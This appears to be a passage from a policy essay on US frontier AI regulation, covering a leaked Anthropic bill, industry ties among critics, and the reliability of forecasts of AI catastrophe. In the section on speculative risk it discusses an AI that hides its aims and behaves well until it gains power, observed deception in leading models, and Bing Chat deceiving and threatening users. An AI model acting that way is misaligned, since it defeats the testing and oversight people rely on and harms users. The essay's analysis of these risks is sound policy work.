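Anthropic had supported state safety laws when its competitors did not, so its own federal proposal is a useful test of the influence claim. *Politico* published a confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on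 the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported these objections:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
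- The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
- The draft would override state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.
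- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter on the first point. Its evaluators would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would lose the licence if something later compromised that independence. Hashim also found improvements in Anthropic's draft, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

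The draft supports part of the influence claim, because a leading developer was proposing rules that would limit the government's power over it. But the rules would not have kept out competitors, who could have bought the same cheap audits. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

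A clause that serves a company's interests can still have a good justification. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch" that had already targeted it. Whatever Anthropic's motive, critics who fear government overreach should see some merit in its proposal to make officials prove their case to a judge. The lack of any standards for evaluators is much harder to defend as protection against overreach.

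### Company ties among the critics

If supporters of regulation can have commercial motives, so can its opponents. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong rules. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that the article did not disclose:

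| Author | Company tie |
|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-founder of World Labs |
| Joelle Pineau | Vice president of AI research at Meta |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Co-founder of :probabl |
| Ion Stoica | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale |
| Percy Liang | Co-founder of Together.ai |

A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had other affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. It did not name the companies, so a legislator who read it still could not tell which authors had a financial interest or what that interest was. Casper and colleagues are right that an article meant to influence policy should have named the companies.

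The size of the interest is less clear. Casper and colleagues say only that future regulation might affect each company. SB 1047 would have placed developer duties on a start-up like World Labs only if it trained or expensively modified a model above the thresholds. Such a start-up might still have lost access to open models, or found investors more cautious. Meta, which published open weights and lobbied against the bill, had a more direct interest. Casper and colleagues identified no such tie for the other twelve authors, who endorsed the same argument.

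Ties between universities and technology companies go well beyond these five people. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point received money or awards from large technology companies or worked for them. This measure is broad, counting an old award as well as a current job. It also does little to explain why academics disagree over regulation, because if most computer scientists have had such ties, many supporters of SB 1047 probably had them too.

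Industry funding could still influence which questions the whole field studies. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis by Abeba Birhane and others, which found that 100 influential machine learning papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Even if every researcher is honest, this emphasis may leave regulators with more evidence of what AI can do well than of the harm it causes.

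### The evidence companies give regulators

Some scholars worry about information capture, in which companies gain influence over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in public comments to US federal agencies. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

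Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

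They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others did, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. About 56 percent of commenters cited their own organisation at least once, and 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

The study measured what commenters cited, not whether regulators listened. Businesses may leave detailed argument to their trade associations, which cited over three times as many legal sources. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony to Congress. The results therefore make one route to capture look less likely, but they don't show that companies lack influence.

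Tran and colleagues go further and suggest that industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since businesses cite so little evidence themselves. That is possible, but they didn't check whether the businesses making those calls were the ones that cited little. Their findings also aren't evidence about whether academics who make the same call are sincere.

### Funding on the side of regulation

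Supporters of SB 1047 also had financial ties. Goldman reported that the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had close links to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on the risk of human extinction from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded other groups that supported the bill. Hendrycks also advised xAI, a frontier developer whose chief executive backed the bill. *Frontier AI Regulation* had some co-authors who worked at AI companies.

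A charitable grant can create a conflict of interest even though it gives the recipient no share of anyone's profits. An organisation funded to reduce catastrophic risk might lose its income and its purpose if it concluded that the risk was small. Hendrycks's role at xAI was a more ordinary commercial tie, but it's unclear whether it gave him a reason to support the bill or oppose it, since the bill would have placed duties on both xAI and its competitors. Readers deserve to know about these ties for the same reason they deserved to know about World Labs.

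Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of SB 1047's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism. This is no better than dismissing Li because she owns part of a start-up. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairer about their own side, acknowledging that the bill's opponents included self-interested companies as well as scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

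A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Li owned a company, but her claim about the kill switch was wrong because the text of the bill contradicted it. Hooker worked for Cohere, which could have gained from looser rules, yet Anthropic's training figures later supported her prediction about efficient models.

Conflicts of interest matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. When Meta argued that SB 1047 could hinder innovation, it was partly predicting its own behaviour, and it had an interest in legislators believing it. The same caution applies when a developer says its unreleased models are too dangerous to leave unregulated, unless it lets independent researchers test them.

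## Whether catastrophic harm can be forecast well enough to guide law

The FRONTIER Act would have assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which requires them to estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can do this for the worst outcome, human extinction. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, only to governments restricting AI based on them.

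People in the industry now publicly estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent. Harford (2026) responded in *The problem with P(doom)* by mocking the habit of making up a number and calling it P(doom), short for the probability of doom. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, used words instead of a number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

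### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with similar past events, a reliable model, or the forecaster's own track record. They think all three are missing for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, such as those of the same age in the same city. Forecasters call this set of cases the reference class. Choosing one always takes judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows how likely developers are to build AI far beyond human ability, or to lose control of it.

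Astronomers can use a model to estimate the chance of an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, even though nobody has watched that happen either. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, and they can extend that relationship to larger asteroids. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The method works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

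Forecasting catastrophic harm from AI requires predicting both technology and politics. Some forecasts estimate when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than any used to model asteroid impacts, and even knowing the correct date wouldn't be enough to predict whether people would stay in control.

Other models divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives an example of how this can fail. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so Silver's estimate was far too low. The steps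 in an AI catastrophe may be linked in the same way, since a company that misses one warning sign is probably more likely to miss another.

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still deserve trust if their past forecasts were often right. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions, have earned trust this way. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting whether AI will cause human extinction. People wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land next year.

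The lack of past cases matters less for the smaller catastrophes that frontier laws cover. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found that deadlier attacks were steadily rarer. Extending that trend to human extinction gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause it in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously, because the trend held over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more. However, the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured is well within the range of the data.

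An analyst can therefore estimate how often attacks of that size already happen. But the analyst can't tell from past attacks how much a new AI model would raise that rate, so they would also need evidence of this marginal risk.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, and they take these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from its results:

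| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert at the top of this range and a superforecaster at the bottom differ by a factor of at least 100. The gap makes sense given the participants' written reasons, in which Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

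The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI, so more debate of the same kind is unlikely to produce an agreed forecast.

The wording of a question can affect the forecast even more than who answers it. titotal cites a survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. With about 8 billion people alive, the first estimate implies 160 million expected deaths, which would justify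 almost any law, while the second implies about 270, which would justify hardly any. Superforecasters and experts may be less sensitive to wording, but this experiment didn't test them.

Estimates from 2026 vary just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The institute contrasts this with a 25 percent estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

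IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a much more alarming study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic within about five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. This looser definition probably explains much of the difference.

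### Whether a track record could reveal exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could have a good track record and still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. Their example uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 if the event happens and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

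Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that when forecasters exaggerate very small probabilities, the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable". Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts before F had a 95 percent chance of the better score. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, each would need to make about a trillion.

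The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions in the example, so luck accounts for most of the difference between their scores. In a tournament they would answer the same questions. They would then give identical forecasts on 99 percent of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. When the true probability *p* is below ε, F's expected lead on a question is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

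Averaged over all questions, including those where the lead is zero, this is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead after *N* questions, the average lead must be about 1.645 times its standard error. This gives

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, the mean and variance both rise to about ε/4. Then *N* ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε, or roughly 1,000 questions. The same method works for the Brier score:

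| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions | About 100,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same questions, all on events below 1% | About 1,000 | About 800 |

Large exaggerations are even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, when the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen, but if 1 percent were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

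Overestimation of rare risks is therefore detectable. A thousand questions is a lot for a panel of people, and the 2022 tournament had only 172 across all subjects. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and they could answer thousands.

The test would still need rare events that resolve within a few years, such as unusual accidents or financial crashes. A forecaster who is accurate about those may be wrong about AI extinction, which is the reference class problem again. That problem is a good reason to doubt that anyone's track record applies to extinction, and the scoring example adds little to the argument.

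### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates exaggerate the risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to AI safety.

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Now that the medians are public, future participants may stay close to them. Their estimates would then agree more without any new evidence.

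titotal adds that people can exaggerate a risk because they want to seem humble. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might give Yellowstone a 5 percent chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, thinking that a lower figure would be overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is weaker. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0 percent and turns out to be wrong, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But as they explain in a footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero, the average is 1 percent. That is also the right figure for calculating expected harm, so a forecaster who reports it isn't exaggerating the risk.

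People might also underestimate the risk, for example because they tend to assume that the future will resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor leave such reasons out of their analysis, arguing that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. Assigning the burden of proof can settle which side wins when the evidence is unclear, but to find out whether the estimates are too high or too low, someone would have to examine the reasons for error in both directions.

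### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI capabilities can often be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor support capability forecasts and say a good record on them would be evidence of skill. Over the last few years, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

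| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and carbon capture to grow much faster than it did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

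These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They wrote that governments relying on any of the tournament's extinction estimates should use the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually do better than experts in a field. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the experts' better results on AI don't show that their median of 3 percent is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

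Taking the median of the participants' forecasts did help, as it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts of extinction from AI would make them more accurate, because most forecasters might share the same bias. The benchmark results give some support to that worry, since both groups were too pessimistic about AI.

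Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. A few months earlier, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5 percent chance of solving one in 2026.

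AI nearly reached the level that forecasters expected for the end of 2026 while they were still being surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

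*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly reaches superhuman ability, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. A legislator who had believed the industry's predictions about capabilities but allowed some extra time would therefore have been closer to the truth than one who had dismissed them as hype.

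Benchmark results may exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's measurement and 41 times Google's.

Definitions cause similar problems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether machine intelligence would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96 percent, but the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires a system to outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the economically useful tasks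 in every mainly non-physical job, at a reasonable cost. Experts estimated an 80 percent chance of this by 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. A law that took effect when machines matched human intelligence could therefore apply decades earlier under the first definition than under the second.

Forecasters have also predicted AI's abilities better than its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them worried about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. But they expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did.

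One of their underestimates is directly relevant to frontier laws. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, and it did. The rating is the company's own judgement of what a model makes possible, and a high rating doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

Some harms have been smaller than predicted. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews predictions Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and he was close on the size of the largest training runs. But he expected a bigger surge in AI propaganda than occurred, and he expected AI persuasion to change people's political views. A catastrophe would depend on both what AI can do and how criminals, companies and governments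 behave. The record is decent on AI's abilities but poor on people's behavior, so faster progress than expected doesn't prove that forecasters also underestimated the danger.

### Speculative risk

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not show whether a very capable system would turn against its users. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats this risk as speculative, meaning that it might be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

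Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that more research can remove from uncertainty that it probably can't, which they call stochastic. Their example of the first kind is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, but the measurements of it were imprecise, and more observations settled whether it would hit. Their example of stochastic uncertainty is a 10 percent estimate of nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects the unpredictable decisions of people in the future.

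Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, in the same category as the asteroid. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI ordered to make paperclips takes over the world to get the materials. They reply that nobody would let such a system make important decisions until it had handled smaller ones well. A robot that ran red lights or stole to fetch paperclips quickly would never get that far. If every dangerous system fails in this way, the true risk is zero.

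An AI that behaved well until it had power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they see it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. People who fear a loss of control doubt that detection methods will keep up as systems become more capable. Research could help settle this, so the label "speculative" is reasonable. But it doesn't mean the risk is small, and a risk can be worth taking seriously while researchers are still measuring it, as a 2 percent chance of an asteroid strike was.

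The comparison with an asteroid also has limits. The asteroid's course was fixed, whereas the danger from AI depends on what companies build, how carefully they test it and whether they respond to warnings. Those are human decisions, like the ones that lead to nuclear war, so misalignment probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. Astronomers also had years to observe YR4 before its possible impact, while the clearest evidence that an AI has been hiding its aims might come only when it acts on them.

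Much of what frontier laws cover isn't speculative in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, although they regard it as an existing danger that AI may worsen rather than as an AI risk. The FRONTIER Act covers help with such weapons as well as models that evade human control, so much of the case for the law doesn't depend on whether loss of control is speculative.

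### What an unreliable probability is good for

A probability can be useful even without a reference class, because words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people. In an experiment described by Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, 23 NATO officers gave widely varying percentages for the same phrases. Using numbers makes disagreements clear and lets readers see how people respond to new evidence. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still predicting that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February.

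Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of this kind work in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many past disputes. They doubt that numbers make the AI debate clearer, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. But their reply shows that numbers can be useful, because it implies that an optimist's estimate would be about 0.015 percent, and nobody would have noticed the gap if Khan had just said "low".

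If a rule is cheap enough, a legislator needs to know only whether the risk is above some minimum. Suppose a rule costs developers $40 million a year and would prevent one in ten catastrophes that each cause $100 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is above 0.4 percent. At $10 billion a year, it would break even only if a catastrophe were certain every year. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the "one in ten" is also a guess, and that a restriction might even make catastrophe more likely. This second worry seems minor for a reporting rule, but it could change the answer for a ban on open weights.

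A legislator would also need to know how a law changes the risk, which a single probability of doom can't show. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is hard for AI. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but it is unclear what AI development without safety work would look like, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

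Alexander describes another problem with forecasting what would happen if a law passed. Legislatures might pass strict laws mainly after a serious warning, so catastrophe could be more common in futures with strict laws even if the laws helped. A forecaster would have to separate the effect of the law from the danger that prompted it. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with a strategy game, which researchers can replay with one change to see its effect.

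The same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their reasons, such as the dangers of relying on a few companies, are also judgements about an unprecedented future, and no track record supports them.

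They also compare AI extinction to an alien invasion, which governments sensibly ignore. Governments ignore it mainly because they have no reason to expect one, rather than because it lacks a reference class. If astronomers reliably detected a spacecraft that would arrive in 20 years, governments would prepare for it even without a similar past event. Judging the danger from AI likewise requires examining whether the arguments for expecting it are good.

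### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to publish model weights must be able to explain why to the people the ban disadvantages. If its reason is a probability that nobody can justify, those people have no good reason to accept the law.

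This idea has a long history in political philosophy. John Rawls, in particular, argued that citizens should justify the use of state power with reasons that others could reasonably accept, including scientific findings that aren't controversial. Forecasts of human extinction from AI are controversial. But Rawls applied this requirement mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. Rules about what a company must do before it releases a product are more like ordinary safety law, so Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the principle is broader and needs its own defence.

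The principle would rule out too much if it applied to every disputed belief. Governments restrict chemicals, medicines and building methods while experts still disagree about how dangerous they are. A supporter of the principle could reply that those disputes are about how large a risk is, while the dispute over AI is about whether there is a risk at all. This difference matters for loss of control, but less for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which existed before AI.

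It also matters which claim about risk a law depends on. Someone can reasonably reject the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but it is harder to reject the claim that the danger is serious enough for developers to check for it and report what they find. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Surveys like this can attract the most worried people, and even a true majority could be wrong. But the result makes it difficult to dismiss concern about catastrophe as the belief of a small group. Many researchers still disagree, so the survey doesn't give a government an uncontroversial reason to stop development.

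The principle mainly protects people from the state, but developers can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. The belief that a powerful model is safe to release is also controversial, and people the model might harm could reasonably reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a state restricts no one by doing nothing. Even so, preventing harm to others is one of the most widely accepted reasons for limiting freedom. Whether that reason applies depends on how likely the harm is, so the principle can't settle the matter without some estimate of the risk.

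Narayanan and Kapoor think scholars' opposition to SB 1047 supports their principle. These scholars opposed the bill as government overreach, and many of them found the reasons for it unconvincing. This is evidence that people care about justification, and a law may be hard to enforce if the people subject to it see it as illegitimate. But some opponents had misread the bill, and the government can correct a misreading without defending a forecast of extinction.

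Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that people with different values can accept, and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be false. They note that transparency rules meet this test. Licences for building models don't, because they would reduce competition even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Encouraging open-weight models doesn't clearly meet it either. Narayanan and Kapoor favour doing so cautiously, but concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one were ever built.

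## How much evidence should come before a rule

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions that rest on disputed beliefs about catastrophe. Many academics who doubted SB 1047 said the amount of evidence needed depends on the rule. In their view, a law that is costly and hard to undo needs stronger evidence than one that only requires companies to provide information.

### The call for a high standard of evidence

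Five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers, including Li and Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

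They didn't define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. Presumably a ban on releasing certain models would count and a duty to publish test results wouldn't, but SB 1047's duty of reasonable care could fall on either side.

Two members of Congress had already applied a similar standard to the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law. But they supported its whistleblower protections and praised its new public reporting requirements.

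The seventeen researchers also wanted governments to prepare for much more powerful and risky models, which they expected in the near future. They called for early-warning systems, more transparency and more research on risk. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a particular dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear might still agree on what to do if it does.

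An article in Transformer pointed out that this closely resembled the "if-then commitments" that METR and others had been developing, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. The article argued that the law should require companies to write and keep such commitments, as SB 1047 would have done. It warned that if legislators started work only after a model crossed a danger threshold, a law might take another two years.

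Even with a blueprint, people can disagree about what evidence should trigger a rule. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Yet in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices who could use those models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet. A rule triggered by expert-level test scores might have taken effect in 2025, but a rule that required proof that models help novices would not have.

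In July 2025 Bommasani, Li, Narayanan and 17 other scholars published a second article, in *Science*, this time disclosing company ties. It put more weight on producing evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that policy could speed up the production of evidence, so that governments would not be "paralyzed" by the lack of it. The *Science* authors recommended that policymakers:

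- encourage developers to have models tested before release, with outside testers, and to publish the conditions of the tests, such as how much time and access the testers had;
- require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments;
- monitor the harm AI does after release, for example through incident databases;
- protect independent researchers who test models in good faith;
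- strengthen society's defences where there is good evidence that a measure works;
- help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

The 2024 statement had said that several questions about disclosure needed further study. By 2025 its main authors were telling governments to require disclosure.

### Why the evidence may not appear by itself

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025, between the two articles. They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the available evidence is a biased sample, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will neglect some dangers.

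One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on their causes, so other researchers couldn't learn from the mistake. The California report cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for transparency about the effects of their models after release.

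Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can count how often a model insults a group of people, but tracing how millions of conversations affect a society is much harder. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that many tests meant to measure a model's safety mostly measured its general ability. A government could therefore have many test results and still know little about the danger.

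An unprecedented accident has no earlier cases to learn from, and a short run of successes is weak evidence that the risk is low. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. Even if each flight had a 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent.

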